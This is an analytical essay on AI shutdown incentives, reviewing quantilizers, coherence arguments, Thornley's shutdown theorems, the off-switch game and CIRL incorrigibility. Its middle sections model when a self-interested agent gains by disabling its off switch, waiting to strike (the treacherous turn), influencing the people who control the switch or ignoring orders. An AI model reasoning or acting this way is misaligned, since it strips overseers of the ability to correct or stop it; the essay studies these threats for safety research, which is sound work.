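If strong search and choice make a dangerous plan more likely, designers could deliberately limit them. Jessica Taylor proposed a way to do this called quantilization, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) describes in its announcement *New paper* (2015). A quantilizer starts with a base distribution D over actions (γ in the announcement), which might weight each action by how likely a person is to take it. It ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction q of the distribution, and picks from that fraction at random. A 0.1-quantilizer picks from the top 10%. With q = 1, a quantilizer imitates the base distribution, and as q shrinks, it approaches an agent that takes the best action the distribution contains.

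A quantilizer picks any action a with a probability of at most D(a)/q, as Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates from Taylor's paper. If c(a) is the cost of the action to people, and is never negative, then

expected cost = Σ Q(a) × c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a) × c(a),

where Q(a) is the quantilizer's probability of picking a. A 0.1-quantilizer therefore has at most 10 times the expected cost of the base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times. The bound holds however badly the utility function ranks the actions.

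Suppose one plan in 1,000 under D gains power, and the utility function ranks it first. The 0.1-quantilizer picks it 1% of the time, the 0.01-quantilizer 10% of the time, and the 0.001-quantilizer always. Limited search has nearly the same effect. An agent that samples n plans from D and takes the best picks any given plan a with probability at most n × D(a), so n corresponds to 1/q. For n = 100 this gives a bound of 10%, close to the 9.5% we calculated.

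Turner and Tadepalli include quantilizers among the agents that tend to seek power. This is consistent with Taylor's result, because they give every outcome equal weight in the base distribution, and most outcomes require the agent to stay alive. Taylor's bound is reassuring only if dangerous actions are rare under the base distribution D or do little harm, and it weakens as q shrinks.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilization to taking a random apple from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. It also raises the question of where a trusted distribution would come from. Human behaviour is the obvious candidate, but people rarely do the things one would want a superhuman machine to do. MIRI also reports that ordinary quantilizers do poorly in repeated games. If a 0.1-quantilizer has a 1% chance of picking the power-gaining plan each time, it has a 63% chance of picking it at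 least once in 100 independent decisions. If it quantilizes each step of a plan separately, the factor of 10 applies at every step, so a harmful five-step sequence may be up to 100,000 times more likely than under D.

To work out when the guarantee holds, Carey split the designer's true evaluation into the utility function the agent receives and a part the designer left out. If the omitted part can contain unlimited harm but only limited benefit, a quantilizer gives the best guarantee. If its harm is limited but its benefit is not, either pure imitation or pure optimisation gives a better guarantee than a quantilizer. If neither is limited, only imitation guarantees anything.

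Carey also tested quantilizers in three simple games, using recorded human play as the base distribution. In one, Hopper, the designers want a simulated robot to move forward, but reward it for leaning forward. The optimiser learned to lean until it fell over. Quantilizers did better than the optimiser on the true objective in all three games, but one clearly beat plain imitation only in Hopper, at q = 0.01. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including a pinball game, the only one of the three where the guarantee applied.

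*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that limiting the amount of optimisation is unlikely to be a worthwhile safety measure, because it restricts planning and execution everywhere and so reduces performance too much. The paper presents shortening the agent's horizon as more promising. It reports that Farquhar and colleagues avoided multi-step cheating in language-model agents by never training on consequences beyond a short horizon and using approval as feedback instead. This changes what the agent has reason to plan for but leaves it as capable as before over short periods.

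### Must a capable agent maximise expected utility?

Many writers expect this kind of imperfection to disappear as agents improve. The usual reason, discussed in Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, is that other agents could exploit an AI that didn't maximize expected utility. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay a penny for each improvement. Starting with A, it pays to swap A for C, C for B and B for A. It then has A again, but has lost three pence.

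*Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) examines the argument that advanced agents will behave as if they maximised expected utility. An agent behaves this way if its preferences satisfy four axioms. If trades could guarantee a loss to any agent that violates an axiom, and advanced agents will avoid such losses, then their preferences will satisfy the axioms.

| Axiom | What it requires | Can trades guarantee a violator a loss? |
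|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The agent prefers one of any two prospects or is indifferent between them | Disputed |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | Yes |
| Independence | Adding the same chance of a third prospect to A and B does not reverse a preference | Yes |
| Continuity | A high enough chance of something better is worth some risk of something worse | No known argument |

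An agent that violates continuity might pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of outcome C, and the same penny to avoid a 0.01% risk or any smaller one. The agent has no guaranteed loss, because its penny removes a risk, though the behavior looks foolish. Bales imagines an AI that would behave this way because it assigns infinite disvalue to infinite suffering.

According to Bales, Elliott Thornley (2023) holds that no exploitation argument for completeness works for advanced AI, though Bales suspects that one does succeed as a claim about behaviour. Suppose an agent has no preference between a violin and a boat, and no preference between the boat and the same violin with a scratch. It might trade the violin for the boat and then the boat for the scratched violin, a sure loss. If the agent remembers its past choices, it can keep its gaps in preference and still avoid this loss by never accepting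 anything worse than an option it has already turned down.

Bales also doubts that advanced agents will avoid every exploitable preference. Companies face fierce competition, yet their boards vote by majority, which can produce the cycle of A, B and C even when each member's own preferences contain no cycle. An exploitable preference does harm only if somebody knows about it, has the goods to trade and wants to take advantage. False information or threats are usually easier ways to cheat an agent, and satisfying the axioms doesn't protect against them. Removing every inconsistency would also take effort that could have gone into other skills, and exact maximisation over a detailed description of the world is computationally intractable.

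A defender can instead claim only that pressure for competence will push agents closer to maximising expected utility, especially in common situations and where others are likely to exploit them. Bales thinks this weaker claim is plausible. In the model of choice, β would then rise more in some situations than in others. That may be enough for a prediction about shutdown if agents often face shutdown or have a lot to lose from it.

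Even if an agent fully maximises expected utility, that fact alone is not enough to predict what it will do, because, as Bales points out, any behaviour can count as doing so. For example, a robot that lets its owner switch it off every night maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to doing so and 0 to anything else. Predicting that an agent will resist shutdown requires the further premise that its goal concerns outcomes that shutdown would prevent.

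Southan, Ward and Semler's *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) denies that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals, and so challenges a further assumption of these models. A chess robot might accept an update that will change its goal from playing chess to playing draughts. Before the update it has not failed to pursue chess, and afterwards chess is no longer its goal.

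A defender of the models could reply that an expected-utility maximiser would refuse the update, because the robot chooses whether to accept it while it still wants to play chess, and accepting would lead to fewer games. This is true of maximisers, but it assumes that an agent ranks whole futures by its present utility function. That requirement is stronger than taking suitable means to whatever ends one has, and whether trained agents meet it is an empirical question. Goal preservation can even conflict with the pressure towards consistency. Bales notes that an agent with cyclic preferences might not want a consistent successor, because the successor would pay for swaps that the agent itself regards as losses.

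### Turner and Ngo on optimal agents

In an online discussion with Alex Turner, who led the work on the 2021 theorems, Richard Ngo argued that optimal agents are not worth studying. He said that a human optimally designed for reproductive success would probably be born knowing an enormous amount, but that this has no bearing on what actual people do. Turner answered that researchers often train agents with algorithms that provably converge to the optimal policy. Ngo replied that the proofs do not hold for neural networks, which are what researchers use in practice.

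Turner then defended optimality as a simplification that can be made more realistic later. Ngo objected that some simplifications describe a different phenomenon. He argued that an optimal policy, which lists the best action for every state, is a cheat sheet that resembles skill only in very simple cases. He added that he knew almost nothing about the optimal policy for the video game StarCraft, but could still say confidently that AlphaStar, a program that plays it, would not take over the world.

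In response, Turner distinguished good and bad uses of the theorems. Suppose the laws of physics would grant godlike powers to anyone who performed a convoluted series of actions. Nearly every optimal agent would perform it, but this isn't evidence about real agents, which would never find it. Avoiding shutdown is different, because people can already see that it would serve most goals, so a superintelligent agent should see it too. The distinction is sound, but the second inference relies on comparing the agent with people, as instrumental efficiency does, and doesn't assume that the agent is optimal.

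Ngo's remaining objection was that training might readily produce networks that follow rules and only rarely produce ones that plan towards outcomes. The rule-followers could earn high rewards without developing convergent instrumental goals. Turner agreed that this mattered but considered it a separate concern. His later theorem with Tadepalli doesn't remove the objection, because a rule-follower that behaves the same way whatever outcomes its behaviour leads to is like the procedure that always takes the same option.

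In his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) used the theorems to predict that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world. He added that such an agent would very probably resist correction, since most goals conflict with ours. He later revisited his discussion with Ngo and wrote that Ngo had been "very right" to call thinking about optimal policies misguided, and that ignoring Ngo had been a serious error that made Turner's own work much less impactful.

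Turner still thinks the theorems are interesting when applied to a utility function inside an agent, which the agent uses to plan in terms of its own concepts, but not when applied to optimal policies for a reward function. On this reading, anyone who wants to apply N/(N + 1) to a trained network has to first show that the network plans with such a utility function.

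## When breaking with humans pays: success, breakdown and waiting

Suppose a trained network does plan with a utility function, and staying switched on would serve its goal. It still has to compare staying under human control with breaking away. Under human control, it can work until somebody switches it off. If it breaks with the humans, by disabling the switch or moving out of their reach, they can no longer switch it off, but the attempt may fail or the agent may break down later. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) reduces this comparison to a few lines of arithmetic.

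### A break that always works

In the model, the agent earns a reward r at every step. While it complies, the humans switch it off with probability h per step (p in the paper), and after that it earns nothing. Complying forever is worth

r + γ(1 − h)r + γ²(1 − h)²r + … = r / (1 − γ(1 − h)).

If the agent breaks with the humans now, it pays a one-time cost C and earns nothing in this step. From the next step on it collects r forever, and nobody can stop it. Breaking is worth

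−C + γr + γ²r + … = −C + γr / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99, h = 0.01 and r = 1, complying is worth 50.25 and breaking is worth 99 − C. The agent therefore breaks if C is below 48.75, which means it would give up almost 49 steps' worth of reward to remove a 1% risk per step. With γ = 0.9 and h = 0.1, the limit on C is 3.74. With γ = 0.5 and h = 0.5, the agent complies even if C = 0, because breaking loses a step of reward now to protect later rewards that it discounts heavily.

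Saklakov assumes that every break succeeds, "to keep the analysis simple". This sets s, the chance of success, to 1, so Saklakov takes Execution for granted.

The paper is a preprint by a single author, and its attributions need checking. One footnote credits Hadfield-Menell and colleagues with proving that avoiding shutdown is optimal for almost every randomly drawn reward function, and another credits the same proof to Turner and colleagues. Clark (2026) points out in *The Veto Variable* that Turner and colleagues' theorem is about "most" reward functions under certain symmetries. For the robot in the hallway, a quarter of goals favoured shutdown. The preprint also concludes that a misaligned agent will almost always gain by breaking with humans, although its examples include a patient agent that loses by doing so when C is 50. But the two value formulas are sound and don't depend on these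 claims.

### A break that can fail

We can relax the assumption of certain success in two steps, neither of which is in the preprint. First, let the break succeed with probability s, and suppose the humans scrap the agent if it fails. The agent pays C either way, so breaking is worth

−C + sγr / (1 − γ),

which is 99s − C in the example. This is more than 50.25 if s is above 0.51 when C = 0, or above 0.61 when C = 10. The threshold depends heavily on how likely the humans are to switch the agent off anyway.

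| Shutdown chance h | Value of complying | s needed if C = 0 | s needed if C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 91.0 | 0.92 | No s is high enough |
| 0.01 | 50.3 | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| 0.1 | 9.2 | 0.09 | 0.19 |

An agent that expects to be switched off soon has little to lose, so it will break with humans even if it is unlikely to succeed, whereas an agent that people seldom switch off needs to be nearly sure of success.

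The agent may also be able to lower h without breaking. Clark argues that the possibility of a human override lowers the value of any goal the agent treats as settled, but that this doesn't determine the agent's response. It might remove the humans, comply, make itself indispensable or influence the people who control the switch, depending on which loses it the least. If the agent in the example makes itself useful enough to lower h from 0.01 to 0.001, it gains about 41 without conflict. People may not find this reassuring, since a switch gives them little control if nobody would ever use it.

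The thresholds also assume that humans catch a failed attempt and scrap the agent. If failures go unnoticed, the agent loses only C and one step's reward, and can carry on as before. At h = 0.01, an attempt with C = 0 is then worthwhile when s is above 0.02, compared with 0.51 when humans catch the failure and scrap the agent. So to predict what the agent will do, we need to know how well people detect failed attempts as well as have an estimate of s.

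### Breaking down afterwards

The second step adds a breakdown risk b, the chance per step that the agent stops working because of faults, lost supplies or failed upkeep after the break. Breaking is now worth

−C + sγr / (1 − γ(1 − b)).

At b = 0.01 and C = 0, even a break that is certain to succeed is worth 49.75, less than the 50.25 from complying. The agent exchanges a 1% risk of shutdown for a 1% risk of breakdown and loses a step's reward. The table shows the highest breakdown risk at which breaking is still better than complying, with γ = 0.99 and h = 0.01.

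| Chance of success s | C = 0 | C = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98% | 0.65% |
| 0.8 | 0.58% | 0.32% |
| 0.6 | 0.18% | Breaking never pays |

Saklakov concludes that if an agent is patient enough, even a tiny shutdown risk can justify a costly break. This is true when b is zero. As γ approaches 1, however, complying approaches r/h and breaking approaches sr/b − C. With C = 0, an extremely patient agent therefore breaks only if

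s > b/h.

If breakdown is half as likely as shutdown, the agent breaks with humans only if its chance of success is better than even. If breakdown is at least as likely as shutdown, the agent never breaks with them, however much it cares about the future.

This lets us test the argument in Neyer's post that a machine should be gentle with people because it depends on them. The argument works only if breaking with humans itself raises b. Hardware also wears out under human control. If a 1% breakdown risk applied both before and after the break, complying would be worth only 33.7 and breaking 49.75. Neyer has to show that people keep the risk down and that the agent could not replace their work.

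The post makes a fair case that upkeep has many parts. A data centre needs memory chips, power supplies, cooling pumps and network cables, each made by a manufacturer with its own suppliers. Suppose each of the agent's dependencies has a 0.0005 probability per step of failing beyond repair, and any one such failure is fatal. Increasing the number of dependencies from ten to forty then raises b from about 0.5% to about 2% and lowers the value of a free and certain break from 66 to 33.

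An agent that knows about ten of its forty dependencies will therefore break with humans when it should comply. Neyer calls this the problem of the self–other boundary, meaning that the agent has to know which things in the world it needs and which it can safely use up. A careful agent would protect more than it needs, because using up something it depends on can kill it, while protecting something it doesn't need only wastes some resources. This caution gives people no protection once the agent knows that it doesn't need them.

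Donald Hobson replied in a comment on Neyer's post that a capable agent would solve these problems. It would understand a power station at least as well as we do and leave it standing until it had something better. Its reliance on human-made chips would be a weakness at first, but it would quickly fix this. Eventually it would consist of tiny self-repairing machines, with a breakdown risk that Hobson put at about 10⁻⁴⁰.

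This describes the position the agent might eventually reach, but it also has to survive until then. Suppose b is 5% for the first 50 steps after the break and 0.01% afterwards. The agent then has only an 8% chance of surviving the first 50 steps, and a free and certain break is worth about 20, far less than complying. If b is 1% during those steps, the same break is worth about 67 and the agent should take it. Hobson's "quickly" therefore needs support more than the figure of 10⁻⁴⁰ does.

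Richard Ngo made a stronger objection, accepting that Neyer's argument counts against suddenly killing everyone but not that it counts against gradually automating people away. An agent could get through most of the dangerous transition while people still maintained it. Neyer welcomed this objection and said that one warning sign would be a sealed data centre that repairs itself and needs only discarded electronics from outside. Neyer had experience of data-centre work at Google, where getting a robot to reseat optical cables reliably had proved very hard, and judged in 2022 that such a data centre was far off.

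Ngo added that rulers who needed cheap labour have often enslaved people instead of treating them gently. An agent that could do the same might keep b low after a break without replacing anyone. Neyer answered that enslaving people would require something like a single world government, since any state that remained free could attack the machine's hardware. They therefore disagree about s and C, because forcing people to work is part of what the break has to achieve.

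### Copies and shared faults

The obvious way to lower b is to make copies. Suppose each copy fails with probability 0.01 per step, independently of the others, and the survivors replace any lost copies before the next step. Then the probability of losing all N copies in the same step is 0.01ᴺ. With three copies, b is one in a million, and with twenty it is Hobson's 10⁻⁴⁰.

This calculation depends on lost copies being replaced. Without replacement, the last of twenty copies survives for about 360 steps on average, less than four times the single-copy average of 100. Neyer thinks the agent needs people for this kind of repair.

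Copies can also share faults. Suppose a tenth of each copy's 1% risk comes from events that destroy all copies at once, such as a flaw in their common software or the loss of the only factory that makes their chips. Two copies then have a joint risk of about 0.11%, and adding more copies can't bring it below 0.10%. To reach 10⁻⁴⁰, the agent would also have to make shared faults that rare.

However, an agent that discounts at γ = 0.99 doesn't need b to be anywhere near as low as 10⁻⁴⁰. At b = 0.001, a free and certain break is worth 90, and eliminating breakdown would raise this only to 99. Redundancy could therefore answer the breakdown argument even with some shared faults, provided that the agent can make repairs.

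Neyer also doubts that copies could trust each other. If two copies disagree, each may conclude that the other is damaged, and a switch that lets the original turn off its copy helps only if the original never goes wrong. Hobson suggested a majority vote among three copies. If each copy is wrong 5% of the time, independently, the majority is wrong 0.7% of the time. But a vote can't correct a mistake that all three make. Three copies of KataGo, for example, would all have judged the ring-shaped group safe.

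Hobson also saw a contradiction in the post's claims that the machine would support people whose goals are completely different from its own, but would be too afraid of an exact copy to make one. The objection seems right about goals. A faulty copy could still be more dangerous than people if it is as capable as the original and they are not. But that defence gives up part of the case for gentleness, because it implies that people are safe for the machine to live with only because they are weak.

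### Waiting for better odds

So far the agent has either broken with the humans immediately or complied forever. Saklakov shows that one of these is always best when s, C and h stay the same, because if breaking is worthwhile, the agent does better to break now than to risk being switched off first. He notes in a footnote that the analysis would be more complicated if waiting made success more likely.

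Suppose the agent's chance of success starts at 0.3 and rises by 0.01 per step, up to a maximum of 0.9. If it complies for T steps and then breaks at no cost, the plan is worth

50.25 + (γ(1 − h))ᵀ × (99s − 50.25),

where s is the chance of success at step T.

| The agent breaks | Chance of success | Value of the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.3 | 29.7 |
| After 20 steps | 0.5 | 49.7 |
| After 40 steps | 0.7 | 58.8 |
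| After 60 steps | 0.9 | 61.9 |
| After 80 steps | 0.9 | 58.0 |
| Never | – | 50.3 |

The agent's best plan is to comply for 60 steps and then break with the humans. Until then it behaves exactly like an agent that will never break with them, so its record of good behaviour doesn't help people tell the two apart. There is a 45% chance that the humans switch it off before it acts.

Bostrom called this pattern, in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and strikes without warning when it is strong enough, the treacherous turn. *Scheming AIs* (2023) points out that his original definition doesn't require the early cooperation to be part of a plan. In the example, an agent that ignores its future strength complies because complying is better at the time. It breaks at step 21, when s first passes 0.51, while the agent that plans ahead waits another 39 steps.

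Planning ahead takes further capabilities. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) argues that a learned system has reason to wait only if it expects the threat of modification to go away eventually, either because training ends or because of its own actions. It could hardly discover this by trial and error, so it would probably have to work it out by abstract reasoning. It could also be wrong and act on an opportunity that doesn't exist.

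*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes the rational strategy for a misaligned system as behaving well until humans can no longer intervene. In our example, whether waiting that long is best depends on h. If the humans switch the agent off with probability 0.05 per step, its best plan is to break after three steps, when s is only 0.33. The chance that it breaks successfully then falls from 49% to 28%, but the chance of a failed attempt rises from 5% to 57%. Stricter oversight in this example therefore leads to more attempts and fewer successes, and whether that is an improvement depends on how much damage a failed attempt does.

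### Three shutdown theorems

These calculations give the agent exact utilities and a discount factor. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) derives similar conclusions from weaker conditions on preferences. The problem in the title is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently.

The First Theorem concerns an agent that can leave the button alone, try to prevent it from being pressed or try to cause it to be pressed. Trying to prevent a press makes it less likely, and trying to cause one makes it more likely. (Thornley calls the probabilities of a press under the three actions f, g and h, but here h remains the chance of shutdown per step.) The action affects nothing else about the future. The theorem has six conditions.

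| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Option Set Independence | The agent's preference between two prospects doesn't depend on what else is available |
| Backward Induction | It predicts what it would choose at the next step and takes this into account now |
| Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation | It doesn't care in itself whether it has tried to influence the button |
| Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries | Moving probability between prospects it finds equally good makes no difference to it |
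| Transitivity | The same requirement as in the argument about exploitation |
| Better Chances | It prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of getting X instead of Y |

**First Theorem.** If such an agent prefers what it expects when the button stays unpressed over what it expects when someone presses the button, it reliably tries to prevent the button from being pressed. If it has the opposite preference, it reliably tries to get the button pressed.

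The theorem requires little competence. The agent has to think one step ahead and believe that its attempt would make a press less likely, even if only by one percentage point. Such a small reduction is enough here, unlike with our thresholds for s, because an agent that tries and fails is no worse off than if it hadn't tried. The probabilities are the agent's own, so the theorem predicts an attempt but not whether it would work. Thornley contrasts such agents with MuZero, a game-playing program that doesn't know people could shut it down and couldn't stop them.

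**Second Theorem.** Suppose an agent satisfies Option Set Independence, Transitivity and Completeness, which rules out gaps in its preferences. If it has no preference between X and Y, then anything it prefers to one it also prefers to the other, and anything it likes less than one it also likes less than the other.

Thornley illustrates this with an agent that discovers facts. Each run is short or long, and the agent finds between zero and five facts in it. Between runs of the same length, it prefers the one with more facts. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one, and the agent can lack a preference in at most six of them. In the other 30 or more, it prefers one run to the other, so by the First Theorem it has a reason to influence the button. An agent that is discriminating enough to be useful will therefore often care whether it is shut down.

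**Third Theorem.** Suppose the agent also treats two runs as equally good when they bring the same utility at every step and end in shutdown at the same time. Then whenever it is patient enough to give up some utility now for more later, it will also give up utility to prevent or cause a later shutdown. The more patient it is, the more it will give up.

In Thornley's example, the agent would rather find 101 facts at the next step than 50 now, so it is also willing to give up the 50 to avoid being shut down before it can find the 101. If it values facts in proportion to their number, any discount factor above about 0.495 produces this preference, so almost any agent that plans ahead would have it. Thornley concludes that impatience might keep an agent safe, but only if people can ensure that manipulating the shutdown button would require the agent to give up more than it is willing to.

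Training the agent to dislike manipulating the button would break the third condition of the First Theorem. Thornley doubts this can give real assurance. An agent trained never to block the button might learn to avoid only that method and still use misleading arguments, threats or a decoy button. Its dislike might also be too weak to stop it when it meets an unusually good opportunity. The first worry assumes the agent can find methods its trainers didn't think of, so it relies on Discovery.

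Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that the First Theorem covers only what an agent prefers before anyone asks it to shut down. The request can change those preferences. Thorstad's example is his dog, which would like to eat something disgusting on the pavement but drops it when told to. A shutdown request is evidence that carrying on may lead to disaster, and an agent that cares about people's wishes will also dislike a history in which it ignored them.

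This is a good reply for agents that care about people to some degree. For an agent that cares only about its own rewards, the request is only evidence that h has gone up. If it expects to be switched off at the next step, complying is worth 1 in Saklakov's model, and a free break is worth more once s is above 0.01. Thorstad accepts that his objection would not apply to an agent with no concern for human preferences, and asks those who expect such agents to defend that assumption. A separate reason to expect compliance is that a machine may defer to humans when it is unsure of its own goal.

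Thornley hopes to remove the completeness condition. Thorstad describes experiments by Cullen and colleagues, who trained agents in small grid worlds to have preferences only between runs of the same length. The agents learned to collect nearly as many coins as possible in whatever time they had, and to choose about evenly between shorter and longer runs. Thorstad objects that this sacrifices performance. Suppose a short run yields one coin and a long run yields 100. An agent that always chooses the long run gets 100 coins, while one that chooses evenly gets 50.5 on average. An agent made safe in this way won't favour staying on even when everybody would benefit.

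### When the humans can strike first

Finally, Saklakov treats the humans as a second player. They either trust the AI or preempt it by trying to shut it down, while the AI either cooperates or fights. The preprint describes the payoffs in words, and the numbers below fit its descriptions, with the humans' payoff listed first.

| | AI cooperates | AI fights |
|---|---|---|
| Humans trust | 10, 50 | −100, 90 |
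| Humans preempt | 4, 0 | −10, −10 |

A pair of choices is a Nash equilibrium if neither player can do better by changing only their own choice. Saklakov claims that trust and cooperation form an equilibrium if the AI would lose by breaking with humans, and that no peaceful equilibrium exists if it would gain or come out even.

The claim is wrong when the AI neither gains nor loses by fighting, as happens if the 90 in the table is changed to 50. If the humans trust the AI, it can't do better by fighting, and if the AI cooperates, the humans can't do better by preempting. Trust and cooperation therefore form a Nash equilibrium, though a fragile one, because the AI would do equally well by fighting. The humans should still trust the AI as long as they put the chance of a fight below 1/16.

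A larger problem is that when the preprint compares the AI's gains from breaking and complying, it assumes a shutdown risk of h per step even if the humans have chosen to trust. If trust means that they never switch the AI off, then h is zero and complying is worth r/(1 − γ), or 100 in the example. A break that always works is worth 99 − C. In general, complying is worth r + C more than such a break, so peace is always an equilibrium in Saklakov's own model.

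This peace would require people to give up nearly all use of the switch and to convince the AI that they had done so. If a break is free and certain to succeed, the AI gains from it once it expects a shutdown risk of more than about one in 10,000 per step. With C = 10, the limit is about one in 800. The model also assumes that the AI earns no more after a break than before. If it could earn twice as much by taking over people's resources, it would gain from a free break whenever s was above 0.51, even if people trusted it completely.

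If the AI gains by fighting humans who trust it, as in the table, then trust and cooperation are indeed not an equilibrium. Open conflict isn't one either, because an AI that expects the humans to preempt gets 0 by cooperating and −10 by fighting. Saklakov overlooks this by arguing that such an AI has nothing to gain from cooperating. With these numbers, both sides choose at random in the only equilibrium, with the humans trusting the AI a fifth of the time and the AI fighting a sixteenth of the time. The most likely outcome, with a probability of 75%, is that the humans shut down an AI that doesn't resist. The conflict that Saklakov predicts requires an AI strong enough to gain by fighting even after the humans have moved against it.

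## Games in which the machine knows more than the person in charge

The players in Saklakov's game want different things, and each knows what the other stands to gain. In the off-switch game, a human and a robot want the same thing, but only the human knows whether the robot's planned action would serve it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, used it to study when a robot has a reason to let a human switch it off. The robot tries to maximise the human's utility but isn't sure what the human's utility function is. It has one action in mind and three possible moves:

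1. It can act at once, bypassing the human, for example by disabling the switch.
2. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
3. It can defer, which means telling the human what it would like to do and waiting. The human then either allows the action or switches the robot off.

Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability q and −10 otherwise. The human can see which it is, but makes the wrong decision with probability e. Acting is then worth 10(2q − 1). A robot that defers ends up doing a good action with probability q(1 − e) and a bad one with probability (1 − q)e, so deferring is worth

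10q(1 − e) − 10(1 − q)e = 10(q − e).

Deferring is better than acting if e is below 1 − q, and better than switching off if e is below q.

| Robot's confidence q | Value of acting | Value of deferring if e = 5% | Error rate below which deferring beats acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.0 | 5.5 | 40% |
| 90% | 8.0 | 8.5 | 10% |
| 95% | 9.0 | 9.0 | 5% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.4 | 1% |

A robot that gets better at working out what people want therefore has less reason to defer to them, unless they also make fewer mistakes. Less deference is sometimes desirable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

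They prove that if the human never errs, deferring is never worse than the alternatives. It is strictly better as long as the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. For a human who does err, they assume that the robot's belief about the action's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The advantage of deferring over the robot's next best move is then

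σ² × (average slope) − |μ| × (probability of a correction).

The slope measures how quickly the human becomes more likely to allow the action as its value rises. A correction is a decision that overrules the robot's best guess. The robot's incentive to defer can be very weak even if the human never makes mistakes. If μ = 10, the advantage of deferring is 0.83 when σ = 10 but 0.04 when σ = 5, so halving the robot's uncertainty removes about 95% of that advantage.

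Designers can't fix this by making the robot as unsure as possible, because a robot that underrates its own evidence chooses worse actions. But the robot does need some uncertainty. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) models a robot that uses machine learning to estimate the human's utilities from what the human communicates. If the human is error-prone, this robot leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

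These results also depend on the robot's goal. If a robot cares only about playing chess, someone reaching for the switch gives it no evidence that chess is worth less. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) models the shutdown problem in this framework by letting the robot block shutdown, cause it or defer, but this robot also aims to satisfy human preferences. Even such a robot may not defer if it can learn about those preferences in another way. It might instead disable the switch, find out what it needs to know and decide for itself.

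### The cost of obedience

In the off-switch game, the robot gives up control when it defers. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied a robot that receives an order each round and decides whether to follow it. Its obedience is the probability that it follows the order, and its autonomy advantage is how much more reward it can expect than if it always obeyed.

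They prove that a robot with a correct model of the human, which infers the human's preferences from the orders, can expect at least as much reward as a blindly obedient robot. It behaves like the obedient robot only if the human is perfectly rational. We can see why by supposing that the robot in our example is 99% sure that its action is good when a human who errs 5% of the time tells it to stop. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the human is mistaken is

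(0.99 × 0.05) / (0.99 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 0.95) = 84%.

The robot does better to ignore the order, because always obeying is worth 0.4 less per decision than acting regardless (9.4 versus 9.8). With a confidence of 60%, the probability that the human is mistaken would be only 7%, and the robot would stop.

As the robot learns, it follows fewer orders, until it follows only those that are optimal. People could then no longer stop it with an order unless it had already calculated that stopping was best. The robot's eventual advantage is larger when the human makes more mistakes, but the robot also takes longer to learn from such a human.

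Milli and colleagues warn that a robot that disobeys a person in order to serve her better can easily serve her worse if its model of her is wrong. For example, a robot furnishing a flat might know that its owner cares about price and comfort but have no concept of allergies. When she tells it not to buy the wool carpet, it would take the order for a mistake. In simulations, robots that lacked some of the features people cared about were less obedient than they should have been, and could do worse than blindly obedient ones. Robots with extra, irrelevant features tended to be too obedient but still gained from autonomy in the end.

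The paper also proposes a test for missing features. The robot starts by obeying a fixed number of orders, ten in the simulations, and checks whether it would have obeyed each one had it been the first order it heard. A robot that uses maximum likelihood estimation should nearly always obey the first order it hears. If the robot often finds that it would have disobeyed, its model is probably missing a feature, and it should keep obeying.

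### A robot with a mistake in its code

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a case that this test would miss. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game.) Suppose the robot's model treats a better action and a worse one as the same. The robot will predict every order perfectly and pass the test, then take the worse action every time.

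Carey's main example is a sign error. A robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 half the time and −50 otherwise. The human knows which case applies. The robot's reward function is correct with probability 0.9, but with probability 0.1 it has a plus in place of a minus, so the robot mistakes the −50 for +54. The faulty robot expects at least 2 from the risky action and takes it whatever the human orders. The result is −50 in 5% of cases, which lowers the game's expected value by 2.5. Nothing in the game is worth more than 2, so the robot isn't worth using, whatever orders the human gives.

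Adding a shutdown command that the robot is free to ignore doesn't help. If the designers hard-code the robot to obey the command, the human can order the safe action first and then shutdown. A working robot then earns 1 and a faulty one earns 0, so the expected value is 0.9. But if the faulty robot can find a way around the place where the command applies, the loss of 2.5 comes back. The hard-coding therefore relies on a limit to what the robot can discover.

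Rewarding the robot for accepting shutdown also goes wrong. If the reward is large, the working robot switches itself off too and does nothing useful. A reward equal to what the robot would otherwise have received is enough if avoiding the command takes a little effort, but it fails if avoidance brings a small gain, for example because the robot can use the button's parts for something else.

The earlier theorems don't cover these cases because they assume that the robot has the right beliefs about the human's preferences, given what it has seen. Carey concludes that the theorems are no substitute for a working shutdown button, and recommends a small module whose code engineers can verify and which works even if the rest of the system contains serious errors. This seems right, because people need the button most when the robot is overconfident, and an overconfident robot has the least reason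 to let them use it. In our example, a robot that is 99% sure of its actions but right only 60% of the time earns 2 per decision, while deferring would have earned 5.5.

### When each side sees part of the picture

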